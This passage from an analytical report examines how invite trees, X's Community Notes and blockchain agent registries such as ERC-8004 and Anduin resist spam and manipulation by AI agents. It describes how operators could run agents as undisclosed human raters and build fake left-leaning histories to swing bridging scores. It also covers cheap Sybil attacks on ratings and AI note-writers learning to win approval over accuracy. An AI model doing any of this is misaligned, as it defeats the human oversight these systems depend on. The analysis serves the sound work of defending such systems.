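Harsher penalties would discourage some good invitations. Suppose a stranger has only a 4% chance of misbehaving, and moderators still blame the inviter half the time. The active member's expected loss is 2% of $500, or $10, which is more than the $5 value of the favour, so it makes sense to refuse someone who would probably have been a good member. People with little to lose would keep inviting, so the penalty could leave much of the inviting to the members least likely to take care.

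### Cutting off a branch

The tree is more useful once an attack has begun. Suppose an operator gets one agent into Lobsters, and every account invites two more as soon as its 70 days are up. The operator would have three accounts on day 70, seven on day 140 and 63 on day 350. All 63 would be on one branch that starts with the first agent, so a moderator who traced the problem back to that agent could remove them with one decision. Before banning anyone, a site could also count votes from one branch as a single vote if their agreement looked suspicious.

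The operator can wait out the 70 days on all the accounts at the same time, but can't hide who invited them. To start again, the operator has to fool or pay another member into sending an invitation. Advogato limited such damage in advance, while Lobsters moderators cut a branch of the invitation tree only after they have found the culprit.

An operator who expects this will add real people to the branch. If the agents also invited 20 strangers who had been asking for a way in, removing the branch would ban 83 accounts, and almost a quarter of them would belong to people who may have known nothing about their inviter. There is a case for penalising a careless inviter, who chose whom to invite, but these people did nothing wrong by accepting.

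Moderators also have to decide how far up the invitation tree to start removing accounts. If they start too low, they miss some of the attacker's accounts, but starting too high removes people who joined years earlier, and near the top it could remove much of the site. Stolen accounts make this decision harder. The notes in *Streaming* record spam from account takeovers in December 2025. If a thief used an old account to invite agents, only the invitations sent after the theft would be suspect.

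Mazurek's guide mentions no automatic removal of branches. *Brainstorming Trust System Ideas*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, looks for a modified invite tree less stifling than a strict one. A site could, for instance, put a banned member's invitees back under the newcomer limits for 70 days. In the example, the 20 innocent people would keep their accounts and the agents could not invite more agents, though the agents could probably still vote while moderators investigated them.

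### Does the tree keep AI-written material out?

The tree does stop crude automation. In March 2026, pushcx described a spam bot that had been trying to submit stories 200 times a second for months without logging in. Any login requirement would have blocked those attempts, but on a site with open registration the bot's owner could have created accounts.

Lobsters members need an invitation, but anyone can propose changes to the site's code on GitHub. In April 2026, pushcx (2026), in *Wrap it in quotes and pray*, listed six pull requests as the past week's wave from language models, with a "maybe?" beside one. Two months earlier, in *What's the over-under on this being vibecoded?*, pushcx had suspected that AI wrote a 1,200-line change from an unknown contributor. Comparing the open and invitation-only parts of the same community seems to give only weak support for invitations, because six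 pull requests are a small sample and people who send code to GitHub often have reasons of their own, such as padding a CV.

Testimony from a member points the other way. In *Proposal* (2026), posted that February, the member asked for a way to flag AI-generated material because the feed was "being DoSed by LLM-authored text and vibecoded software". (To DoS a service is to flood it until it stops working, and to vibecode is to have a language model write a program from prompts.) The invitation tree is badly suited to this problem. Members mostly share links to other websites, and someone with a spotless ten-year record can post an AI-written article without realizing it. Others post their AI-assisted projects under their own names, and their inviters might see nothing wrong with that.

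The closest available count is of members who dodged the rules. Lobsters introduced a "vibecoding" tag in April 2025, and some members who saw a warning about the tag removed the tag and posted anyway. Others did the same with a warning about posting their own work. pushcx used to see this about twice a week. After a change that stopped the submission form from reappearing with the warning, the rate fell to perhaps once a week over three weeks. pushcx thought this was promising but said the numbers were too low for much confidence. Everyone who dodged the warnings had an inviter, and changing the form may have done more to stop them than the invitation tree had.

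Several other things could explain why Lobsters has less AI-written material than an open forum, if it does. The site passed 20,000 accounts in April 2026, nearly 14 years after its launch. That is an average of about 28 new accounts a week, few enough for a few active moderators to glance at each one. The site is strictly about computing, and members' own work should make up less than a quarter of what they post, so advertisers have little to gain. The blogger artlu, who dislikes such restrictive norms, concedes that they seem to provide an effective structure for serious communication, and lists the invite tree as one of several features. To separate these effects, someone would need to compare AI-written submissions on Lobsters with those on an open site of similar size, topic and moderation.

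Invitations have a clearer advantage over written applications, because a member who invites a colleague doesn't have to judge a stranger's writing. Willison (2025) quotes Kyle Kingsbury, who suspected a spammer of using a language model to write plausible applications to a server on the social network Mastodon. Kingsbury didn't have the time or energy to keep screening them, and knew that a wrong decision could cut a real person off from a community. Invitations lose this advantage when they go to people the member has met only online.

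### Rules for AI-written posts

Lobsters was still working on its rules in mid-2026. On 28 May, pushcx discussed an early draft of a guideline on language models. Summaries of later sessions, up to mid-July, don't mention an adopted version or a rule for accounts run by agents.

In the meantime, members and moderators have been improvising. According to the February proposal, members either flagged AI-written posts as spam or put the vibecoding tag on anything a model had helped make. The proposal's author also remembered moderators deleting posts as off-topic when they amounted to "I vibecoded something". In *startup slop*, steipete reports that a moderator banned all links to steipete's domain because agents help write parts of the blog, which steipete openly acknowledges.

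Moderators can also be wrong about who wrote something. In *Banned on Lobsters*, antonmedv denies using a language model for a post that moderators judged to be AI-written, and says they misread a sarcastic comment. The moderators also cited self-promotion in the ban, which lets antonmedv keep posting, but without links to the author's own blog or GitHub projects. The invitation tree can't resolve this dispute, because an inviter could confirm that antonmedv is a real person, but that wouldn't settle who wrote the post.

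### People who don't know anyone

After taking over the site, pushcx offered invitations to blog readers they had already met or spoken to. This is a sensible way to find trustworthy people, but it favours those who go to the same conferences or talk in the same chat rooms. A self-taught programmer without such contacts has a harder time getting in, however good their comments would be. Mazurek says that people whose work a member has submitted can ask for an invitation in the site's chat if they can show that they wrote it. This helps outsiders who publish, but an agent that runs a blog could ask for an invitation in the same way.

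Stricter liability would narrow the circle further. In *ActivityPub spam, onboarding*, an exchange on Mastodon, one user suggested giving everyone a single invitation and banning anyone who used it on a spammer. Another replied that this would destroy a community or leave it open to only a very small group, and that vulnerable people might suffer most. The same user doubted that the threat would do much to stop bad actors. Neither user offered data, but the reply is consistent with the model above, in which the threat deters careful members before sellers.

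Stein (2023) wrote that Lobsters "didn't end up growing into what I hoped", but he was still proud of the invite tree. Slow growth has also helped keep the site manageable, and it is hard to say how much of the slow growth came from the tree and how much from the narrow subject. The social network Bluesky used a similar system only during its private beta. Techdirt's *How Bluesky’s Invite Tree Could Become A Tool* argued at the time that the tree could encourage better behaviour, and compared it to the way some early underground internet communities had protected themselves.

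When antonmedv built a rival site, Crow Watch, after the ban, he still chose invitations, calling them the simplest way to keep spam down. Crow Watch needed members before anyone could invite their friends, so it began with a temporary link that let anybody register. Nobody will answer for those early members, who will be at the top of the site's invitation tree because no one invited them.

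## Community Notes on X: AI may write, only humans may rate

Lobsters admits people whom a member vouches for, while Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, accepts strangers and AI agents. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and they rate one another's notes. AI agents have written notes since September 2025, but X does not let them rate any.

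Most users see a note only after raters have approved it. Writing a note is therefore a proposal, much like a pull request, while rating is an oversight power shared among a large crowd. That power matters because notes reduce the spread of misleading posts. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

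A rater marks a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. If X simply averaged these numbers, whichever political camp had more raters could decide what everyone saw. X uses *bridging-based* rating instead, which credits a note for winning over people who have disagreed in the past. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core:

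predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the overall mean, and the rater term i_u is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The factors f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If both are positive or both negative, the rater will probably like the note. The note term, i_n, is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

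The software searches for the values that best fit all the ratings, without any input about the raters' politics. People who keep agreeing end up with similar factors. In practice, negative factors correspond closely to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters. *Be verified*, an explanation of the system on the forum LessWrong, gives 0.4 as the usual threshold for showing a note.

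Suppose 80 right-leaning raters (factor +1) and 20 left-leaning ones (factor −1) rate two notes. The overall mean is 0.3, and no rater is unusually generous. Each note gets 80 helpful votes and 20 unhelpful votes.

| | Right-leaning raters in favour | Left-leaning raters in favour | Note's viewpoint factor | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
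| Note B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from the right and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the left, which matches the votes. Viewpoint explains most of note A's support, so the note term is small. Note B has the same 80% approval, but viewpoint explains none of it.

The real system adds other models and filters, and it needs about ten ratings to show a note or five to reject one. Most notes stay marked "needs more ratings" indefinitely.

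### Judging first, writing later

According to *Be verified*, contributors need a verified phone number, an account more than six months old and no violations of X's rules. X admits eligible people at random, in batches. At first they can only rate notes. Social Media Today, citing X's rules, explains that they gain points when a note ends up with the status they voted for and lose points when it ends up with the opposite status. At five points they can write notes.

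According to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, a rating counts towards this record only if the contributor cast it before the note got its first verdict, so copying a settled result doesn't improve the record. X also gives more weight to raters who have been good at predicting what people of different views will find helpful. Writers have a separate score based on how their notes fare, and they lose the ability to write notes if it falls too low.

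Contributors can rate notes before they earn the right to write them, which reverses the order on Stack Overflow, where oversight powers come later. One new rater among dozens has little influence, which limits the risk, but an attacker who only wants to rate doesn't have to earn any reputation.

### How an agent earns a larger quota

X announced AI writers on 1 July 2025 with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (quoted in The Week, *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). The first one started on 2 September. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents are admitted.

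An AI agent's operator needs an X account that doesn't already belong to a contributor, with a verified email address and phone number. The agent then submits at least 50 test notes, which software checks. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must pass at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. A third check uses a model trained on past ratings to predict whether people would find the notes helpful. Human ratings aren't used directly until the agent has passed.

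From then on they determine how much the agent can write. X calculates a hit rate:

(notes shown − notes judged unhelpful) ÷ all notes.

An agent with a hit rate of 5% may write 15 notes a day, rising to 50 at 10% and the maximum of 500 at 20%. An agent whose last ten verdicts include eight rejections is limited to two a day. Above a small minimum, no agent may write more than five times its recent daily average, so an operator can't slowly build a good record and then flood the site. Agents with better records also get longer lists of posts, from about 430 a day to more than 24,000.

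An agent can never use this reputation to gain the right to rate notes. X's interface lets it fetch posts, test, submit and delete notes, and look up results, but has no function for rating. Raters see a purple text label on AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues counted 65 accounts that had started the process, of which 32 had published a note and 19 were still active.

In February 2026, X added *collaborative notes*. Its AI model, Grok, writes a draft, and contributors rate it and suggest changes that Grok may adopt. The final decision still depends on ratings. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* quotes Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, saying that other AI writers might later get suggestions too.

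### The case for keeping raters human

Li and colleagues proposed this division of labour shortly before the first agents arrived. Three of the paper's nine authors, including Coleman, worked for X. They argue that people's trust in a note depends much more on who evaluated it than on who drafted it. An AI writer can read widely and work fast, and if it writes something slanted, people with different views can refuse to approve it. If AI also rated the notes, Community Notes might become another form of top-down fact-checking, which many people already distrust.

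They expect people to remain better than AI at covering breaking news and niche subjects, and at judging whether readers would want a note. Ratings could also be used to train the AI writers. In what the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback, a model predicts how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft, calculates the note term from those predictions, and rewards the AI for raising it.

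The paper acknowledges four risks. AI writers trained to score well could become good at writing persuasive but wrong notes. People may stop writing notes if AI writes most of them. Notes may converge on one bland, inoffensive style. And there may be more notes than volunteers can rate.

This argument is about legitimacy, and the paper reports no experiment comparing human and AI raters. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) wants to try AI raters because human attention is scarce. Several models trained on past ratings would represent different political views and make a first assessment. Their ratings would be clearly labeled and count for less than human ratings.

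That might sort the queue well enough, but it would weaken the formula's central assumption. Agreement between left and right is informative because the two groups have separate reasons for their opinions. As with the agents that check fixes for Stack Overflow, two copies of one model could share a mistake, even if each had learned to rate like a different group. The AI writers already choose their drafts using models that predict human ratings, so an AI rater trained on the same data would tend to approve the drafts those models had selected.

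### Three evaluations and who wrote them

Three 2026 evaluations report the results. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X. Purnell analysed X's public data, and Miller and colleagues described the whole programme from inside the company.

| Evaluation | Authors | Involvement of X staff | Main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Two MIT researchers | Not authors, but the researchers thank three of them for discussions and had written the 2025 paper with them | November 2025 to January 2026 |
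| Purnell | A researcher at the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes heavier regulation of platforms | None stated | September 2025 to March 2026 |
| Miller and colleagues | Six members of X's Community Notes staff | Wrote the paper and run the largest AI writer | June 2026 |

Li and Bakker's agent wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, though only 814 of the posts had notes from both the agent and people. The researchers collected 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

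| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to all users | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Judged unhelpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

X shows AI writers a post only after enough users have asked for a note or questioned the post, while a person can write a note as soon as they see it. When both wrote notes on the same post, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Later notes get fewer ratings, and the software pulls every note's score towards zero, with less effect as ratings accumulate.

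A simplified version, with a made-up strength of 5, multiplies the score by n ÷ (n + 5), where n is the number of ratings. A note that deserves 0.5 would score 0.25 after five ratings, 0.40 after twenty and 0.45 after fifty. Two equally good notes could therefore have different outcomes only because one arrived later.

To remove this effect, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. The share of notes that would have been shown did not differ significantly. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time, rated the AI note higher 15.8% of the time, and rated the human note higher 13.2% of the time. AI notes were therefore at least competitive with human notes on these posts.

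The abstract describes the AI notes as better received "across raters with different political viewpoints", and the simple averages support that, but the statistical models show a less even advantage. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. In the model that treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, AI notes scored lower than human notes among raters beyond about +0.55, well to the right. A weakness like that will count against AI notes in an algorithm that requires agreement from both sides, even if their average rating is good.

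Purnell's results seem to contradict the field study. Over seven months, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that got a verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful and 68.5% of the human ones.

Much of the difference probably comes from which posts people choose. In Li and Bakker's sample, human notes succeeded twice as often as in Purnell's, because their sample contained posts that many users had already flagged. Across all of X, people also write notes on obscure posts and cryptocurrency scams, while AI writers work from lists of posts that users have questioned. Purnell's figures show how often each group's notes appear, but they are weak evidence that an AI writes a better note on a given post.

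Miller and colleagues, who work at X, report that the 28-day average of notes shown per day rose by 86.0% between early September 2025 and 20 September 2026, the highest figure for overall growth. In June 2026, X's agent, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. Among posts with a shown note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had none.

Miller and colleagues call AI writing "additive", which seems right for many posts but may be too generous overall, because an 86% increase in shown notes is compatible with some displacement of human writers. If X showed 100 notes a day before AI writers arrived and 186 a year later, and the Community Writer still had its June share of 52%, it would have written 97 of the 186. The other 89 would have come from human writers and other agents, so the number of human notes shown would have fallen by at least 11%. This compares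 figures from different months, and human writers may have had other reasons to do less.

Purnell found no such displacement up to March, when people were still proposing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. But *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) presents evidence that getting notes published helps motivate people to write them, so people may eventually stop if the Community Writer keeps proposing notes before they do. In June 2026, when it and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it had deleted.

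### Fourteen accounts on the other side

X's rule that only people may rate is harder to enforce than its rule about writing. An honest operator registers an agent as a writer and accepts the label, but a dishonest one can let an agent run an ordinary contributor account. A phone number and six months of history don't prove that a person is choosing the ratings. X bars contributors' accounts from becoming AI writers, but an operator can still use a second account to rate their own agent's notes.

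Bridging makes the simplest Sybil attack useless. In the earlier example, every right-leaning rater already supported note A, so an operator could add a thousand right-leaning accounts without raising the note's score. But 14 accounts with left-leaning histories, all voting for note A, would lift its note term just above 0.4. Seven such accounts voting against note B would be enough to hide it. These figures assume that everyone's viewpoint factors stay the same, and they ignore X's other filters.

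Creating those histories would take time, because the agents would have to rate like left-leaning contributors until the software placed them on that side. They would then depart from that pattern on the notes they were meant to influence. X publishes contributors' past ratings under pseudonyms, so an agent would have many examples to imitate. It could also build a good record while doing so, since it is possible to predict which notes will succeed, as X's own software routinely does.

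Random admission means the operator must prepare more accounts than will get in. Li and colleagues also say that Community Notes systems already limit each account's influence and look for coordination. They say the system should keep developing ways to prove that each rater is a distinct human, which suggests that it could not firmly guarantee this in 2025. None of the three evaluations estimates how many raters are agents.

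Real people can coordinate their ratings too. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel owner's posts as unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its helpful status. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty other such requests from that channel and another. It is hard to know how many subscribers were eligible to rate, or whether they caused the change, but hiding a note takes far fewer votes than getting one shown.

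Another form of borrowed reputation breaks no rule. X users often ask Grok whether a post is true, and a contributor could ask it about a note and vote as it advises. If Grok wrote the note, the human vote would add almost no independent judgement.

### A shortage of raters

Volunteers were overstretched before AI writers became common, and AI has increased the number of notes they could be asked to read. AI agents proposed 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, so they had practically no chance of appearing.

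So far, AI notes seem to need fewer ratings for each note shown. Purnell counted 304 ratings per shown AI note and 908 per shown human note, and the Community Writer received 22% of all ratings in June and produced 52% of shown notes. The first comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because contributors may keep rating a note on a popular post long after its outcome is clear. But the Community Writer also deliberately saves raters' attention by skipping posts that few people will see and deleting notes that look likely to fail, checking each note every minute once it has three ratings.

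The savings depend on agents skipping posts that don't need a note, which they do less well than people. On posts with both kinds of note, raters who had criticisms said the AI note wasn't needed 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Li and Bakker found that this often happened when their agent took a joke or an opinion literally. Purnell estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on ratings that dismissed AI notes as unnecessary, assuming 90 seconds per rating.

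The shortage of ratings is clearest for collaborative notes, which AI drafts and people help revise. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Human suggestions generally made the drafts more helpful, especially when they challenged the main claim. But collaborative notes reached readers less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and a major reason was that they received too few ratings. They mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes, so low interest in those posts may be part of the problem.

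Nobody has yet shown that AI notes are driving raters away. X's staff suggest the reverse may be true, because people may enjoy rating notes that go on to appear, but they didn't test this.

### Helpful is not the same as true

All three evaluations measure success mainly by what raters think. The Community Writer's main model learned from notes people had found helpful, and another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. A third model compares each draft with the last 100 successful notes and the last 100 failures. An agent developed this way could earn better ratings by becoming more accurate, or by learning which tone and sources make raters comfortable.

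Some of the evidence is reassuring. In Li and Bakker's study, raters tagged AI and human notes as incorrect at similar rates (24.0% and 22.6% of critical ratings), although raters fooled by a false note would not have tagged it as incorrect. The AI notes also cited sources with better reputations than the human notes did. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes.

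The admission test checks only that a link works, so it would miss the problem Wiki Education found on Wikipedia, where real sources didn't contain the information cited to them. The Community Writer does more, comparing posts that contain images or video with screenshots of the sources. X lacks a simple audit in which independent fact-checkers grade a random sample of shown notes without knowing who wrote them. If AI notes scored well with raters but worse with the fact-checkers, X would know that its AI writers had learned to win raters' approval rather than to be accurate.

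### Whose system is it?

Miller and colleagues write that "users, not the platform or an AI" control which notes appear. Raters do make that decision for each note, but under rules that X sets. The company chooses the threshold and filters, admits raters, and decides which posts an AI writer can see and how many notes it may submit.

Outsiders can check much of this because X publishes the algorithm and the data behind it. De and colleagues ran the algorithm's main scoring step on the full history of ratings in less than a day. If X secretly promoted a note that the ratings didn't support, someone could notice. But outsiders can't tell from the data whether the ratings came from people, and publishing a rule doesn't give contributors a say in changing it.

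X also has an interest in the results because it runs the largest writer, the Community Writer. This agent uses the same public interface as everyone else's agents, with the same quotas and raters, and its code is open. But the staff who run it also work on the system that sets the quotas. The agent also uses a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data, which looks like a real advantage because X forbids other developers to train foundation or frontier models on its content.

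Seven accounts wrote about 74% of the AI notes in Purnell's data, and Purnell couldn't tell who ran them. Quotas apply to each account, and one operator may have several accounts, as X does. Raters can reject any note these accounts propose, but rating can't make up for notes that nobody chooses to write.

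## Agent registries: what happens when reputation is open to any account

On X, agents may write notes, but only people may rate those notes. ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, lets any account rate an agent except those of the agent's owner and anyone the owner has authorised to run it. Its designers want agents to consult these ratings when choosing whom to hire, so anyone who can move a rating can affect another agent's income. Rating is therefore an oversight power, and an account can use it without any track record.

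A *blockchain* is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, which makes old entries very hard to alter. Anyone can create as many accounts as they like, but each new entry costs a small fee. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also run programs, and the ERC-8004 registries are such programs.

### What the registries record

The first draft of the *ERC-8004* standard (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries for agents that deal with strangers. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it. The reputation registry collects feedback from the agent's clients. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as having someone else rerun a job and compare the results. Such checks could be much better evidence than ratings, but nobody had deployed that registry on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

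In the 2025 draft, an agent that accepted a job would authorise the client to rate it afterwards, but the version in use has no such step. Authorisation would have stopped strangers from damaging an agent's score, but also let an agent avoid ratings from clients it expected to disappoint. Neither version stops an operator from praising their own agent through a second account.

An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings are attached to the token. A buyer therefore gets the agent's past ratings, even if they replace the program behind it. Such sales are an ordinary feature here, whereas accounts on most of the sites in earlier sections change hands quietly.

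### 173,473 agents, few of them offering anything

ERC-8004 launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and 155,300 feedback entries.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
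| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave feedback | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median fee for one entry | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had never linked to a description. On BSC, most of the descriptions were the same template sentence about a trading agent.

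The feedback also had little evidence behind it. Reviewers may attach proof that they paid the agent or gave it a task, but on each blockchain, at least 95% of the entries whose supporting files the researchers could read included neither kind of proof. On Base, the researchers also looked for the type of payment agents normally use, but 93.8% of reviewers had never made one to anyone, and these reviewers had written 94.9% of the feedback. Some may have used a free service or paid in another way, but this is unlikely to explain most of the entries.

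### One rating against 1,552

The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in summary is a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating can move the average to any target t:

new rating = (n + 1) × t − n × m.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would lower its average to zero and cost less than six cents in fees on any of the three blockchains.

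Honest entries can distort the average too, because reviewers use the same field for different things. Some enter a score out of 100. Others enter 1 to report that an agent is reachable, or 1,600 to report that it earned $1,600. Labels are supposed to distinguish these uses, but reviewers don't apply them consistently. On Ethereum, some ratings labeled "review" were out of 5 and others out of 100.

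The standard's designers knew that a plain average was unsafe. Software that requests a summary has to list the reviewers to include, and the specification warns against including everyone. It leaves outside services to decide which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

They recommend using a median, limiting how often one reviewer counts, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. A median would keep the single absurd rating from distorting the score, but someone with many accounts could still outnumber 1,552 honest ratings with 1,553 bad ones for about $4 in fees on Base, plus the cost of sending each account its first coins. The typical rated agent would be much easier to outvote, since agents on Base averaged 4.3 ratings.

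Giving more credit to long records has the same weakness. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for combining an agent's ratings from several blockchains, would halve the score of an agent with one rating and give full credit to an agent with 1,024 or more. On Base, 1,024 ratings cost $2.76 in fees. The proposal would also add lasting penalties for misconduct, which ERC-8004 lacks, but someone would need the power to impose them.

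There is little money to steal so far. Among agents on Base to which the researchers could trace payments, the median agent had received $0.70, which is still 259 times the fee for one rating.

### Following the first coins

A new blockchain account can't pay a fee until somebody sends it coins. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. They traced each reviewer back through the chain of accounts that had first funded one another, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They then removed the flagged reviewers' feedback and recalculated every score.

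| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback flagged | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |
| Median change in score, for agents with both kinds of feedback | −7.0 | +10.3 | +9.0 |

On Ethereum, agents' scores fell when the researchers removed the flagged feedback, so that feedback had been raising their scores. In a separate breakdown in the paper's appendix, which flags slightly more of Ethereum's feedback, the median fall was 11.0 points, and 15.9 for agents that listed a service. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of those agents, compared with 26% of all rated agents on Ethereum. This is the pattern one would expect from paid or self-made praise, since operators with something to sell have the most to gain from a better score.

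The contrast with other agents is less secure than it looks because 144 of the 164 Ethereum agents in the breakdown with both kinds of feedback listed a service, leaving only 20 for comparison. OB-David also found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that busier agents on Ethereum tend to have better reputations. Agents that do business may simply collect more feedback of every kind.

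On BSC and Base, removing the flagged feedback usually left nothing from which to recalculate a score. Where some feedback remained, scores rose in the main results, but the appendix shows a rise of 9.1 points on BSC and almost no change on Base. The researchers describe much of the feedback activity as automated seeding, in which programs work through long lists of agents and leave similar ratings on each, so the higher scores don't show that somebody was attacking these agents. On BSC, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 entries, about three-quarters of all the feedback there, and 73% of those entries gave a score of 70. On Base, reviewers used one label 2,946 times and entered zero every time, apparently to answer a yes-or-no question. Averaging such entries with scores out of 100 lowers the result even if nobody means any harm.

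### What a shared funder proves

Two reviewers with the same first funder may belong to one operator, or they may be strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange. The researchers left out funders that were programs, but exchanges also pay customers from ordinary accounts. A company that gives each new user a few cents for fees would produce much the same pattern. It is therefore better to read the flagged shares as feedback that may not be independent than as feedback known to be fake.

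The payment evidence adds to this doubt. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the entries with proof of payment and the same share of those with no evidence. They note that the registry doesn't check these proofs, so a reviewer can make one up. But 669 of the entries cited payment codes that matched real transactions, nearly all through a single escrow service. Either operators were paying their own agents through it, or the method flagged some genuine customers.

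The method also misses operators who fund their accounts with coins withdrawn from several exchanges, because those accounts have no common source. The main test ignores accounts funded by programs, which leaves another gap. In one case on Base, an operator used a program to fund 80 accounts. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. The researchers found this group separately, by tracing the program's funding transactions back to the account that had ordered them.

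Even with these errors, the study gives outsiders a better view of possible collusion than they have on most sites. Nobody outside Reddit can see which accounts share an owner, and on Wikipedia only a few volunteers can see connection data.

### Anduin: counting money that the attacker can't get back

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used payments instead of ratings. The researchers worked at Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar agents mostly use. They collected records of 66 million payments made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 through x402, a system that lets a program pay for a web service as part of requesting it. The payments were worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent.

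Anduin gives each buyer its own ranking of providers, starting from those the buyer has already paid. Suppose your agent has paid a weather service $4. A second customer has paid $8 each to the weather service and a translation service, and a third has paid each service $1. Your agent has never used the translation service, but the payments form a path to it through the other two customers.

Anduin measures how much trust can pass along such paths, using the maximum-flow calculation that Advogato used for certificates. In its strictest version, the translation service scores 4, because your agent can pass on no more trust than the $4 it has spent. The researchers prefer an amplified version, which multiplies that $4 by the number of customers who link the two services. This raises the limit to $8 and the translation service's score to 8.

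Now suppose an attacker owns the translation service. The attacker can create a thousand customers and have them pay the service any amount, because the money comes back to the attacker. But these customers must also pay the weather service, which keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score can't exceed the amount lost this way, however many accounts the attacker creates.

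The study tested the rankings on 813 buyers who, in the 30 days after a cut-off date, paid an established provider they had never used before. For each rule, it measured how often the rule had ranked that provider first, then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put a new provider at the top of every buyer's list.

| Ranking rule | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
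|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers in the whole market | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, strict version | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, amplified version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The second rule is the standard way to recommend things to similar customers. The amplified version was about as accurate but cost 23 times as much to manipulate. That cost, $8,259, is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. The advantage shrinks for an attacker who aims lower. A place in the top 25 costs 11 times as much as under the standard rule, and first place on the biggest buyer's list costs only $291, though that buyer had spent $12,612.

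### What the simulated attacker couldn't do

These costs rest on the strong assumption that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer has already paid. An attacker can sell something useful. If your agent pays $1 to a decent weather service that belongs to the attacker, a thousand fake customers can then each pay $1 to the weather service and $1 to the fake translation service. The attacker loses only the fees, which come to $34 for the 2,000 payments at the paper's average of $0.017. The amplified version's formula would give the translation service a score of 1,000. The strict version would limit the score to 1, but it was poor at predicting what buyers wanted, partly because so many providers tied.

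The simulation also leaves out providers that earn real customers and then start to cheat, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils. The proof treats payments from honest customers as a sign of real service. But customers pay before they know whether the service is good, so a disappointed customer's payment looks the same as a satisfied one's. About half of the buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them.

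The number of different days on which a buyer returned would be a better sign of satisfaction, and using it improved the amplified version's accuracy to 25.5%. The researchers left it out of their main cost estimates because they couldn't put a price on a day's wait, which any number of accounts can share.

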